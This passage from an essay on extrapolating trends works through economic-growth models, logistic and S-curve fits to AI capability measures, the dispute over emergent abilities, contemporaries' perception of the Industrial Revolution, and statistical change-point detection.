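The average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola. In this model, a new mode exists on a small scale long before it noticeably affects total growth. The figures in the table imply that industry made up about 1.4% of world output in 1790 and raised the world's growth rate from about 0.82% to 0.87% a year, a difference nobody could have measured at the time.

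Hanson suggests looking for processes that were already growing at the new rate inside the old economy. His best candidate is science, where the number of journals doubled every 15 years from about 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. He considers this only weak evidence, and unlike an observer in 1790, he knew which doubling time to look for.

The mode with a 58-year doubling time seems to be there mainly to make the change from farming to industry gradual enough. Hanson therefore tried another way of combining an old mode x and a new mode y:

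(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a).

If a is 1, this is a plain sum. For other values, the growth rate is still a weighted average, but the weights are proportional to xᵃ and yᵃ, so the shift from one mode to the other takes 1/a times as long as in a sum. Hanson's fit gave a = 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and a = 0.094 for the change to industry, so the industrial transition takes more than ten times as long as it would in a sum.

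This version needs only three modes and fits about equally well, with an average error of 1.7%. But it gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years instead of 15, and industry does not become the larger part until 2020. The same record of total output therefore fits two very different accounts of what was growing inside it.

As a test, Hanson refitted both versions to the data up to 1900 and forecast growth over the next century. The sum of exponentials predicted a 35-fold increase and the three-mode version a 22-fold one. The actual increase was 37-fold. The three-mode version estimated the industrial growth rate almost correctly but put the transition about forty years too late. Hanson concludes that such models estimate growth rates better than dates, which limits their use to an observer who wants to know when a change will come.

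This success does not settle Garfinkel's question of whether growth accelerated all along or in separate episodes. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* also leaves the question open. A commenter on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* points out that anyone who describes history as "some curve plus an error" can make any curve fit unless they also specify how the errors behave. Hanson's models have eight adjustable numbers, and the early data are poor.

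Hanson also asked what would happen if a new mode outpaced industry by as much as earlier modes outpaced their predecessors. Output would double in about two weeks, or within days according to the December 2000 version of his paper. Suppose such a mode first had a noticeable effect in 2041. Growth that year would be 6% above its old rate, for example 5.0% instead of 4.7%, and in 2040 the difference would have been less than a fifteenth of that. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Two or three past transitions are a very weak basis for such a forecast, but the arithmetic is sound. The faster the new mode grows, the sooner the transformation follows the first visible change in total output.

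### A ceiling above the line

Logistic growth can also look like a straight line on a logarithmic plot. Written for continuous time, the curve is

f = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where L is the ceiling, t₀ the date of the midpoint and k the growth rate when f is very small. Its growth rate at any moment is

k(1 − f/L).

At a tenth of the ceiling, the percentage growth rate is still 90% of its initial value, and at the midpoint it is 50%. If a quantity doubles every two years when it is small, it takes about seven years to go from 1% to 10% of its ceiling, and its doubling time lengthens only from 2.0 to 2.2 years. Over the next six years it reaches half its ceiling, and its doubling time lengthens to four years.

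The slope on a logarithmic plot is the growth rate, so the line bends at the rate

−k² × (f/L) × (1 − f/L).

This expression is always negative, so the line bends downward throughout and has no strict inflection point, unlike the ordinary plot. Its magnitude is greatest when f is half of L, so the growth rate falls fastest when the yearly gains are largest.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading AI models, measurements that METR had treated as exponential growth. The curve's midpoint fell on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its midpoint value, so the fit allowed at most one more doubling after that date. Gregory Lewis's *General capability* (2026) gives a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6.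 The horizon therefore more than doubled between these two models, exceeding the limit the curve had set. Estimates this high are imprecise, but the gap is large.

The fitting method probably contributed to the error. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes, so the few recent models with long horizons largely determined the curve. METR had minimised the error in logarithms, which gives a doubling in 2020 the same weight as a doubling in 2025. The logistic fits about twelve times better when the error is measured in minutes, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair. They wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. They showed that the data could not rule out a ceiling, although the particular ceiling they predicted was wrong.

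### A line that depends on new inventions

A technology can reach its limits without slowing the overall trend if another one takes over. Suppose a new technology arrives every ten years and multiplies performance by ten before it stops improving. As long as new technologies keep arriving, performance grows about 26% a year. If each technology's S-curve overlaps with the next, the logarithmic plot may look almost straight, even though no single technology has improved exponentially for more than a few years.

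Ge and colleagues also modelled a case where the supply of new technologies ends. They treated AI ability as a product of components, each following its own S-curve. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the components' growth rates add up. (When components are summed, as in the example of the new sector, their growth rates average instead.) With k equal components and evenly spaced midpoints, growth starts at k units, loses roughly one unit each time a component passes its midpoint, and stops well after the last midpoint. A fixed set of S-curves therefore produces a line that gradually flattens, and it stays straight only if new components keep arriving.

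Ge and colleagues applied a two-component version to AI, with one component for the ability of the basic language model and the other for the improvement from training models to reason step by step, which began with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. The fit put the midpoint of the basic models in November 2024 and that of reasoning in June 2026. Its forecast of overall ability was close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so when the paper appeared in February nobody could have told from the trend which forecast was right. That depended on whether there would be another breakthrough as large as reasoning, which Ge and colleagues left to people who know the technology to judge.

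A straight line can also depend on rising effort. The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline* uses Moore's law, measured in transistors per chip, to argue that people should expect exponential progress by default. This argument faces the objection that the inputs may need to grow exponentially too. The inputs for chips have grown exponentially. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, estimates that keeping transistor counts doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

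They write the relation as

growth rate = research effort × research productivity.

If growth stays the same while effort rises 18-fold, each researcher contributes one eighteenth as much to the growth rate as before. Effort doubled about every ten years over some four decades. The plot of transistor counts would look the same if a constant number of engineers had found each doubling as easy as the last. But the two cases imply different futures, because the number of researchers cannot rise 18-fold every forty years indefinitely.

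Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, also observes that keeping up with Moore's law is getting more expensive, but that some past slowdowns ended in a burst of innovation. Rising costs are therefore a reason to expect a slowdown, but they don't show when it will happen or how long it will last.

Charles Jones found something similar in US income per head, which has grown at close to 2% a year since the late nineteenth century. In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995), he imagined an economist in 1929 who extended the trend of the previous fifty years to 1987. The forecast would have been wrong by only about 5%, despite the Depression, the Second World War and the arrival of computers.

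Yet the causes of growth changed greatly during this period. Americans spent more years at school, and a growing share of them worked in research. In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), John Fernald and Jones attribute more than three-quarters of growth since 1950 to these two changes. Neither can continue for ever, since people cannot spend their whole lives at school or all work in research. If the accounting is right, the line has been straight because two temporary increases happened to keep it straight. The accounting depends on a model of growth, however, and Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* warns that people may not trust highly specific explanations of why growth has been roughly constant since 1900.

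### The same progress on different scales

All these examples involve quantities with a natural unit, such as dollars or transistors, but ability has no such unit. In another post for Princeton CITP, Felten plotted the strength of chess programs in Elo points, chess's rating system. The ratings rose in a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power grew exponentially. Felten took this as evidence of diminishing returns, and argued that if designing better machines is like chess, self-improving AI will not cause an intelligence explosion.

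But an Elo rating is a logarithm. A player 100 points stronger than an opponent should win 64% of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiply the odds by 1.8. The straight line in Elo points is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. Felten's conclusion may still be right, but it depends on Elo points being the better measure of how good a machine is, and the graph doesn't show whether they are.

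Lewis makes this argument about AI as a whole. He compares METR's time horizon with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. The index has risen roughly in a straight line, while time horizons have risen exponentially. Lewis argues that both show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes. In METR's data, an increase of six percentage points in the share of tasks solved corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon, so steady gains in the score appear as exponential growth in the horizon.

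He suggests that this pattern comes from people and has little to do with AI. The time a person needs for a task seems to rise exponentially with its difficulty, so a machine that improves by equal steps of difficulty will complete tasks that take people exponentially longer. He also points out an odd result of treating time horizon as the amount of ability. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which added 426 minutes, would count as more progress than all previous progress in AI put together.

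The last point is weaker than it sounds, because it applies to any exponential, including the growth of a bank balance, which nobody finds absurd. It does suggest that people do not mean time horizon when they speak of ability. The ECI is not a neutral alternative either. Its unit depends on the assumption that scores rise with ability along a particular S-shaped curve, on which going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other curves could fit the scores about as well. Lewis concludes that general capability has "no good y-axis". Time horizons also depend on the statistical model, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gets new estimates by fitting other models to METR's data.

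*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about single tests. FrontierMath, for example, has about 300 hard mathematics problems. If a new model solves 60 more than the last one, progress in mathematics may have sped up, or the model may have learned one technique that solves 60 similar problems. The score would be the same in both cases. Agreement between tests helps less than it seems to, because twenty benchmarks with the same trend may amount to only three independent pieces of evidence.

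A smooth change of scale can turn a straight line into a curve, but it cannot create or remove a sharp corner. Suppose that ability y grows at speed y′, and that a test reports g(y), where g is a smooth, rising function. The test score then rises at speed g′(y) × y′, so if y′ suddenly triples, the speed of the score also triples, whatever g is. A scale that has a corner of its own can create or remove one in the plot. Lewis suspects that METR's scale has such a corner, because its test suite joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones.

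### The dispute over sudden abilities

This problem of scale became the subject of a dispute about AI in 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. It argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating the performance of small models. If so, people following a trend line would have no warning of some of the most important changes.

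In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness often came from the researchers' choice of measure. Suppose that an answer has ten parts, such as the digits of a long number, and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each part right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises steadily, the score changes like this:

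| Each part right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

A researcher who scores only whole answers sees scores near zero and then a sudden jump. The logarithm of p¹⁰ is ten times the logarithm of p, so the jump disappears on a logarithmic plot, provided the test is large enough to measure scores near zero. According to Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Schaeffer also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition models, for which nobody had claimed emergent abilities, by applying similarly harsh scoring.

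Later work found sudden improvements that smoother scoring did not remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their results on 12 tests with their training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. On eight tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which used examination questions and mathematical word problems, models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. On the two examination tests, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A third measure, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold, but they argue that such an improvement does not always mean better performance on the task.

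*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found another kind of jump in models trained to add numbers. Training runs that differed only in their random starting point fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous measure. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that better measures smooth out some jumps but not others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) agrees, and adds that researchers still cannot say which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

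Schaeffer's argument therefore explains part of the evidence. Where it applies, an observer with a finer measure could have anticipated the ability. A finer measure helps less when there is a real threshold. The models in Du's experiment kept improving on other tests before they reached a loss of 2.2, but an observer could not have worked out where the threshold was from their scores on the difficult tests.

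### What to plot instead

An observer can detect a composition effect early by plotting the ratio of the new sector to the rest of the economy on a logarithmic scale. If both grow at constant rates, the plot is a straight line from the first year, whose slope is the difference between their continuously compounded growth rates. In the example of the new sector, the ratio has grown elevenfold by year 10, when total output is only 1% above its old path. The difficulty is choosing the sector. An observer in eighteenth-century England would have had to pick out coal, for instance, from many other growing trades.

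Plotting a quantity's growth rate against its size can help reveal a possible ceiling. An exponential makes a level line, a logistic makes a straight line that slopes down to zero at the ceiling, and a hyperbola makes one that slopes up from zero. Hanson drew such a graph for world output, partly to avoid choosing an arbitrary date from which to count backwards, the choice that had produced Kurzweil's apparent countdown. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* similarly plots the doubling time of world output against its size. On a graph of growth rate against size, the line for world population would have turned down soon after 1963, some thirty years before the total fell below von Foerster's curve.

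The disadvantage is noise. If each year's figure can be wrong by 1% in either direction, the growth rate between two successive years can be wrong by about two percentage points, which is enough to hide a change from 1% to 3%. Averaging over ten years reduces the possible error to about 0.2 points a year, but the observer has to wait ten years.

When a trend depends on rising effort, the graph should show that effort too. A graph of Moore's law would include the number of researchers as well as the number of transistors, and a graph of American income would include years of schooling and the share of people working in research. An observer can then ask how much further each input can rise, which is often easier to judge than the future of the trend.

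When a plot's unit is doubtful, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking specific milestones, how much people use AI and what they will pay for it. Use and payment can be measured in hours and money, which are natural units, but these figures tend to arrive later than test scores and are harder to collect.

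## Did people see the Industrial Revolution while it was happening?

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo were the leading British economists of the years that textbooks call the Industrial Revolution, and all three expected growth to stop. Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, Malthus his *Essay on Population* in 1798 and Ricardo his *Principles of Political Economy* in 1817. Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, argues that they understood their economy very well and had good reason to rule out the growth that followed.

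### Why growth had to stop

With the steps written out, the economists' argument is roughly this:

1. Production needs land, labour and capital. People can add labour and capital almost without limit, but the amount of land is fixed.
2. Nearly everything people make comes from the yearly produce of the land. This includes food, wool, leather and timber, and also metal, because smelting uses wood or charcoal.
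3. To produce more, people must therefore farm worse land or work the existing land harder. Either way, each additional worker or pound of capital adds less than the one before.
4. Wages and profits fall as a result. A temporary rise in wages doesn't help for long, because population grows until wages are back at their customary level.
5. Eventually nobody gains by investing more, and the economy enters a stationary state.

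Smith described low returns as the condition of a country that had acquired its "full complement of riches". Ricardo wrote that the limited powers of the land would make these low returns permanent.

Smith also had a real example in the Dutch, who had been richer than the English for most of two centuries. He thought their province of Holland was close to its limit. He judged this from interest rates, since people lend at low rates when they have few profitable uses for their money. The Dutch government could borrow at 2% and the English government at 3%. Modern figures suggest he was right. By Wrigley's account, the share of Dutch people living in towns of at least 5,000 fell from 33.9% in 1700 to 29.5% in 1800. In England in 1800, about 40% of workers were in farming, roughly the same share as in the Netherlands in the 1670s. An economist who expected England to grow as the Dutch had and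 then stop was extrapolating from the best example available.

### The premise that coal removed

Coal made the second step false. The supply of land was still fixed and farmland still gave diminishing returns, but a growing share of production no longer depended on that year's plant growth. Coal is the remains of plants that grew about 300 million years ago, and burning it releases energy those plants stored from sunlight.

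The change took a long time because coal was at first useful only for heat. It could replace wood under a salt pan or a dye vat, where a metal wall kept the smoke away from the product. Smelting iron with coal was more difficult because impurities in the coal spoiled the metal, and smelters needed decades of trial and error to solve this. Movement still came mostly from muscles, fuelled by food and fodder, until the steam engine turned heat into mechanical work.

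Wrigley estimates that all the plants in the United Kingdom could capture energy equal to at most about 40 million tons of coal a year. British mines were already producing over 20 million tons a year in the early nineteenth century, and they produced 287 million in 1913. In Times Higher Education's *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise* (2005), the historian of economics Roger Backhouse reports that replacing the coal of 1800 with firewood would have taken 15 million acres of woodland, about a quarter of the island. At that rate, replacing the coal of the 1850s would have taken more than the whole island.

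### Three centuries of coal

A column on the economics site VoxEU gives Wrigley's estimates of the energy used in England and Wales from the 1560s to the 1850s, counting people's food and animals' fodder as well as fuel. Coal's share of the total rose from 11% to 92% over that period. The table below shows continuously compounded yearly growth rates calculated from these estimates. The last column shows how fast the total would have grown if coal and all other sources had each kept a constant growth rate, with the same first and last values.

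| Period | Coal's share at the end | Coal | Everything else | Total energy | Total at constant rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1560s–1600s | 19% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1600s–1650s | 33% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 1650s–1700s | 50% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| 1700s–1750s | 61% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 1750s–1800s | 79% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 1800s–1850s | 92% | 2.8% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 1.7% |

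Total energy grew by well under 1% a year until the 1750s, then by 1.6% and later by 2.5%. Someone with only this series would place the turning point in the second half of the eighteenth century, close to the traditional date of the Industrial Revolution.

Coal use per person has no comparable break. Total coal use rose about 244-fold while England's population rose five and a half times, so use per person rose about 44-fold, doubling on average every 53 years. The VoxEU column calls the rate remarkably uniform. That slightly overstates it, since even total coal use rose by only 68% in the first half of the eighteenth century. But between the 1800s and the 1850s, when the population roughly doubled, use per person grew by about 1.4% a year, very near its average for the three centuries.

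The composition effect therefore explains most of the acceleration in total energy, without any sudden event in coal mining. It alone would have raised growth from 0.5% to 1.7% a year, even if coal had kept growing at the same rate. The rest of the acceleration came from coal growing faster after 1750, largely because there were more people to burn it.

Extrapolation from 1700 would have worked well or badly depending on the series. Extending the growth of total energy since the 1560s would have given a forecast for the 1850s that was 74% too low. Extending coal and everything else separately and adding the results would have given one only 25% too low, which is very good over 150 years. Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* puts coal's growth at about 1.7% a year from 1560 to 1800 and notes that coal overtook firewood in the early seventeenth century, so the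 trend was already long-standing by 1700. It was also conspicuous, since about half the tonnage of the English merchant fleet carried coal along the east coast at the end of the seventeenth century.

But nobody in 1700 could have drawn up the table. Historians assembled it only recently, after agreeing on common rules for measuring energy. *Energy, Entropy, Constraints, and Creativity in Economic Growth and Crises* points out that the eighteenth century had no physical concept that covered wheat, firewood, wind and coal, and that scientists worked out the concept of energy only in the nineteenth. Without it, people had no reason to add a horse's oats to a ton of coal.

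### How slow growth was

Economic output would have been a poor guide even with modern statistics. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output per head began to rise quickly after 1785, but in the 1980s Knick Harley and Nicholas Crafts revised the growth rates sharply downwards. Crafts estimated that output per head grew by 0.31% a year in 1700–60, 0.01% in 1760–80, 0.35% in 1780–1801 and 0.52% in 1801–31.

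At 0.35% a year, output per head takes 200 years to double. Over ten years it rises by 3.6%, which one bad harvest could hide. The rate was almost the same at the end of the eighteenth century as at the beginning, so even perfect accounts would have shown hardly any acceleration in output per head. Total output did accelerate, from 0.69% a year in 1700–60 to 1.32% in 1780–1801, but most of that was population growth.

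The lower growth estimates also meant that Britain had started richer, because historians had not changed their estimates of its output in the mid-nineteenth century. On Crafts's figures, national output in 1760 was about 60% larger than Deane and Cole had thought. Much of Britain's lead over its neighbours must therefore have opened up before the Industrial Revolution.

Wrigley concludes that the remarkable thing was "the absence of any deceleration". By the early nineteenth century England's population was growing fast enough to double in just over 40 years. In earlier centuries such growth would have pushed living standards down, but this time output per head kept rising slowly. This was hard to notice, because an observer had to expect a decline and then see that it hadn't happened. Malthus and Ricardo were better placed than almost anyone to notice, because they had predicted the decline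 themselves.

### When did growth begin?

Historians still disagree about when the Industrial Revolution happened. *Spread of the cycles* gives the conventional account, in which manufacturing changed between about 1760 and 1840 and growth in output per head rose abruptly around 1800. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues find slow growth in Britain from 1270 onwards. Wrigley thinks output per head grew at much the same rate from the early seventeenth century to the middle of the nineteenth.

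Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, approach the question through wages and population, which are among the best-recorded series for the period. Their simplest model is

W = (1 − α) × A × (Z / L)^α,

where W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land, L is the number of workers and α measures how important land is in production. If productivity stays the same, more workers mean lower wages. The Black Death of 1348 and later plagues cut the population by half, and wages rose. As the population recovered, wages fell again, and by 1630 England was back at almost the same combination of wages and population as in 1300. If productivity had grown in the meantime, wages would have been higher for the same population. During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together, which the model can explain only by rising productivity.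 The full version dates the start to 1600.

That date has stayed the same in every revision of the paper, but the date of the later acceleration has changed. Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) quotes the original abstract, in which productivity rose 4% a decade from 1600 to 1810 and then much faster. In March 2023 Bouscasse and colleagues estimated growth of 3% a decade until 1760 and 6% from 1770. In September 2024 they revised this to 2% a decade until 1800 and 5% from 1810 to 1860. The 2% figure appears in the published paper, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson's *When Did Growth Begin?* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025). Within three and a half years, the same three economists moved the turning point about forty years earlier and then back again, even with two centuries of hindsight and much the same evidence.

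Part of the wider disagreement is about which quantity to date, since productivity, output per head, total output and energy all had different histories. But estimates of the same quantity also conflict. Gregory Clark estimates that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while Bouscasse and colleagues find that it nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850.

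In Bouscasse and colleagues' model, coal weakened the economists' argument by reducing α, the importance of land in production. For illustration, doubling the number of workers cuts wages by 29% if α is 0.5, but by only 7% if α is 0.1. Land rents rose only modestly after 1760 while labour and capital grew enormously, and from this they estimate that α fell rapidly. They attribute much of the faster growth in output during the Industrial Revolution to this fall. Ricardo's law of diminishing returns held throughout, but it applied to less and less of the economy.

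### People who did notice

Other people saw much more than the three economists did. Patrick Colquhoun, a London magistrate who collected statistics, was one of the earliest. In *A treatise on the wealth, power, and resources, of the British Empire* (1814), he wrote with astonishment about how fast manufactures had grown in the previous thirty years, and named steam engines and textile machinery among the causes. He claimed that a trend existed and that it had sped up.

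Robert Owen, who managed the cotton mills at New Lanark in Scotland, made the same two claims a year later and added a third, that the growth of manufacturing was transforming society. His *Observations on the Effect of the Manufacturing System* dated the change to the previous thirty or forty years, before which Britain had been "essentially agricultural". It cited the 1811 census, which counted 26% more families in trade and manufacturing than in farming. Owen wrote that factories had already altered "the general character of the mass of the people", mostly for the worse, and asked Parliament to limit working hours and keep young children out of the mills.

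Owen's recognition of the transformation was impressive given the evidence available in 1815. Yet he also thought it highly probable that Britain's export trade had "attained its utmost height" and would gradually decline as other countries caught up. Exports kept growing for most of the century.

Thomas Carlyle's 1829 essay *Signs of the Times* is often cited as evidence that people recognised the Industrial Revolution as it happened. Carlyle called his era "the Age of Machinery, in every outward and inward sense of that word". He meant habits of thought as much as engines, and he measured nothing, so his claim was about the transformation of society, not a rate of growth. He also wrote that everyone knew the present was a crisis, but his evidence was that Parliament had lifted the legal restrictions on Protestant dissenters and Catholics. He remarked that people would be wise indeed if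 they could "discern truly the signs of our own time".

The historian Thomas Babington Macaulay came closest to the method of the trend forecasters. In an essay for the *Edinburgh Review* in 1830, he argued that England had been getting richer for centuries despite wars and bad governments, and he saw no reason to expect this to stop. He imagined the British Isles in 1930 with fifty million inhabitants, better fed and housed than people in his own day, and with machines in every house that worked on principles not yet discovered. The population turned out to be about 49 million. Macaulay's forecast assumed that a long trend would continue and did not require him to identify a turning point.

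The mathematician Charles Babbage, who designed early calculating machines, answered the economists' argument most directly. In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), he wrote that steam had already added "millions of hands" to the population of a small island. Because these hands needed no food, production could grow without the land having to yield more. He made the same point about the new railway between Manchester and Liverpool, which carried half a million passengers a year. If each saved an hour, the country gained the equivalent of 167 extra workers "without increasing the quantity of food consumed".

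Babbage also considered two reasons why growth might stop. He accepted the first, that any particular machine approaches perfection and then hardly improves, but thought it impossible that every kind of machine would reach that point together. The second was that the world's coal would eventually run out. He expected people to find other sources of power long before then, and suggested the tides and volcanic heat, which Iceland might one day export. He also wrote that the power of mind over matter might advance "with an everaccelerating force", although he warned that a sober reader could find this too speculative. Within fifteen years of Ricardo's *Principles*, Babbage had recognised the trend, described a transformation and thought further acceleration possible.

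### The name

The French economist Adolphe Blanqui wrote of an "industrial revolution" in England in 1837, and credited it to James Watt's steam engine and Richard Arkwright's spinning machinery. Friedrich Engels used the term in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* in 1845, and remarked that people were only beginning to recognise the revolution's historical importance. The term became familiar in English largely through the Oxford historian Arnold Toynbee, whose lectures on the subject were published in 1884, a year after his death. Toynbee started his account in 1760, more than a century before the term became familiar.

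Wrigley's *The classical economists* (2016) treats the late spread of the term "Industrial Revolution" as indirect evidence that contemporaries did not see the change. This evidence is rather weak, because Owen described most of what Toynbee later did without having a name for it, and Danto's argument gives a reason why names for whole periods tend to come late. Blanqui and Engels also used the term early, while total energy use was still accelerating.

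### Data, theory or the choice of witnesses

The data available to Smith are enough to explain why he didn't see the Industrial Revolution. If Crafts is right, output per head had barely grown for more than a decade when *The Wealth of Nations* appeared. No one had taken a national census either. Smith did know about coal, and observed that British manufacturers had mostly settled in districts where it was cheap. But he had no sign that cheap fuel would let England avoid the stagnation that followed Dutch growth. Macfarlane, in *E.A. Wrigley and the Riddle of the World*, quotes Wrigley's judgement that it was still reasonable to fear such stagnation until almost the middle of the nineteenth century.

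Some later economists missed the change even though they had evidence of it. Ricardo wrote when coal was supplying about four-fifths of the country's energy, and he discussed mines in a short chapter of the *Principles*. He treated them as a kind of land, with rents set by the poorest mine in use. He knew the facts but his theory led him to misclassify them, much as Darwin and Sedgwick had walked past the marks of the glaciers without recognising them. John Stuart Mill is a clearer case. In 1848, when coal supplied about nine-tenths of the country's energy, he still wrote that the materials of manufacture all came from the land and that diminishing returns must eventually apply to industry too, although he was less gloomy than Ricardo about the outcome.

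In Ricardo's defence, wages seemed to confirm the theory. They stagnated in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, and Bouscasse and colleagues attribute this to rapid population growth, as Malthus would have. An economist who checked the theory against ordinary people's living standards would have had little reason to give it up.

The broader claim that contemporaries missed the Industrial Revolution depends heavily on which contemporaries you consider. Smith died in 1790, and all three economists reasoned about the economy as a whole, where the change was hardest to see. Owen and Babbage spent their time among mills and machines. British mills used nearly a hundred times as much raw cotton in the early 1830s as they had sixty years before, so people in the trade could tell that something unusual was happening without national accounts.

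Choosing witnesses with hindsight can also mislead, because people still quote Babbage and Macaulay for having turned out to be right. Plenty of writers in those years predicted ruin or wonders, and without a full list of them we can't calculate how many such claims came true. Risi and colleagues could do this for the diplomatic cables. Colquhoun and Owen are safer evidence because they were describing growth that had already happened. Both wrote roughly thirty years after they thought it had begun. An observer in 1790 would have had at most fifteen years of it to go on.

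## How long does it take to confirm that a trend has changed speed?

Even with perfect records, fifteen years might not have been enough for an observer in 1790 to confirm that the growth rate had changed. The wait depends on the size of the change, how much the readings fluctuate from year to year, and how many false alarms the observer will accept. Statisticians first worked out how these are related for factory inspectors, who want to find out quickly when a machine has gone out of adjustment.

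### False alarms and delay

Suppose a machine fills bottles and the amounts vary with a standard deviation of σ. An inspector who reacts only to single bottles more than 3σ above the average raises a false alarm about once in 740 bottles. If the average then rises by σ, he needs 44 bottles on average to notice, because he ignores bottles that are only slightly too full.

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total instead. For each bottle, the inspector works out how much more probable the reading would be after the shift than before it, and adds the logarithm of this ratio to the total. If the total falls below zero, he resets it to zero, so that a long quiet period does not count against a later change. He raises the alarm when the total passes a threshold b. In symbols,

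Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + ln(f₁(xₙ) / f₀(xₙ))),

where f₀ and f₁ are the probability densities of a reading before and after the shift. In the example, a bottle at the old average lowers the total by 0.5, and one that is 2σ above it raises the total by 1.5. With the same rate of false alarms as before, this rule (CUSUM, for "cumulative sum") notices the shift after about ten bottles.

According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), as the threshold b rises, the time between false alarms grows in proportion to eᵇ, while the delay in detecting a change grows only in proportion to b. The delay is roughly b / I, where I is the average amount of evidence in each reading after the change. For a shift of size d in normally distributed readings, I = d² / (2σ²), which is 0.5 for the bottles. Raising b by one therefore makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer and adds about two bottles to the delay.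 If the shift were half as large, it would add about eight.

Gary Lorden, a mathematician at Caltech, showed that no rule can do much better. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, considered rules that run for at least γ readings on average before a false alarm. He measured the delay for the least favourable date of the change and the least favourable readings before it. When γ is large, this delay cannot be much shorter than

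ln γ / I,

and Page's rule comes close to it. *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) credits the full proof that Page's rule is optimal to Lorden and, in 1986, George Moustakides.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the bound in terms of evidence. An alarm requires ln γ units of evidence, and each reading supplies I units on average. The paper is about detecting when a language model starts making things up. In that case each token (a word or part of one) supplies about 3.5 units, so a detector allowed one false alarm per 100 tokens needs little more than one token. Each reading of a slow trend supplies much less evidence, so confirming a change takes many more readings.

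The formula is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms. For the bottles it gives a delay of 13, whereas Page's rule takes about ten. The formula is more reliable for predicting how the delay changes. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds ln 10 / I, or 4.6 bottles, to the delay. Someone who watches 100 series instead of one, and wants no more false alarms in total, must make them 100 times rarer in each series and so wait for about nine more readings. A similar preference for avoiding false alarms is one reason economists date recessions so late.

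### A rule of thumb for slopes

A change of slope takes longer to notice than a sudden shift because the new trend at first barely differs from the old one. Suppose yearly temperatures fluctuate around their trend by σ = 0.1 °C, and warming speeds up by Δ = 0.01 °C a year. After t years the temperature is tΔ above the old trend, so that year's evidence is (tΔ)² / (2σ²). This is 0.005 units in the first year and 0.5 in the tenth. An observer who accepts one false alarm in a century needs ln 100, or 4.6 units, and the accumulated evidence passes this in the fourteenth year. The first seven of those years supply only about a seventh of the evidence.

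This calculation assumes that the observer knows both slopes and only has to decide between them. Usually the new slope is unknown and the observer has to estimate it by fitting a line to the n readings since the change. The standard error of a fitted slope, its typical error from chance, is σ divided by the square root of Σ(t − t̄)², where t̄ is the middle year. For n consecutive years that sum is n(n² − 1)/12, or roughly n³/12, so

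standard error ≈ √12 × σ / n^(3/2).

By convention, a change is significant if it is at least twice its standard error, which chance alone would produce about one time in twenty. Setting Δ equal to two standard errors and solving for n gives

n ≈ (2√12 × σ / Δ)^(2/3).

For the temperatures above, an observer needs about 17 years of data to have a 50% chance of a significant result. The chance is no higher because noise pushes the estimate below the true value half the time. An 80% chance takes about 21 years. Either halving the noise or doubling the change in slope reduces the 17 years to 11.

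The rule also works for growth rates if the readings are logarithms, which is how analysts usually test for a break in AI progress.

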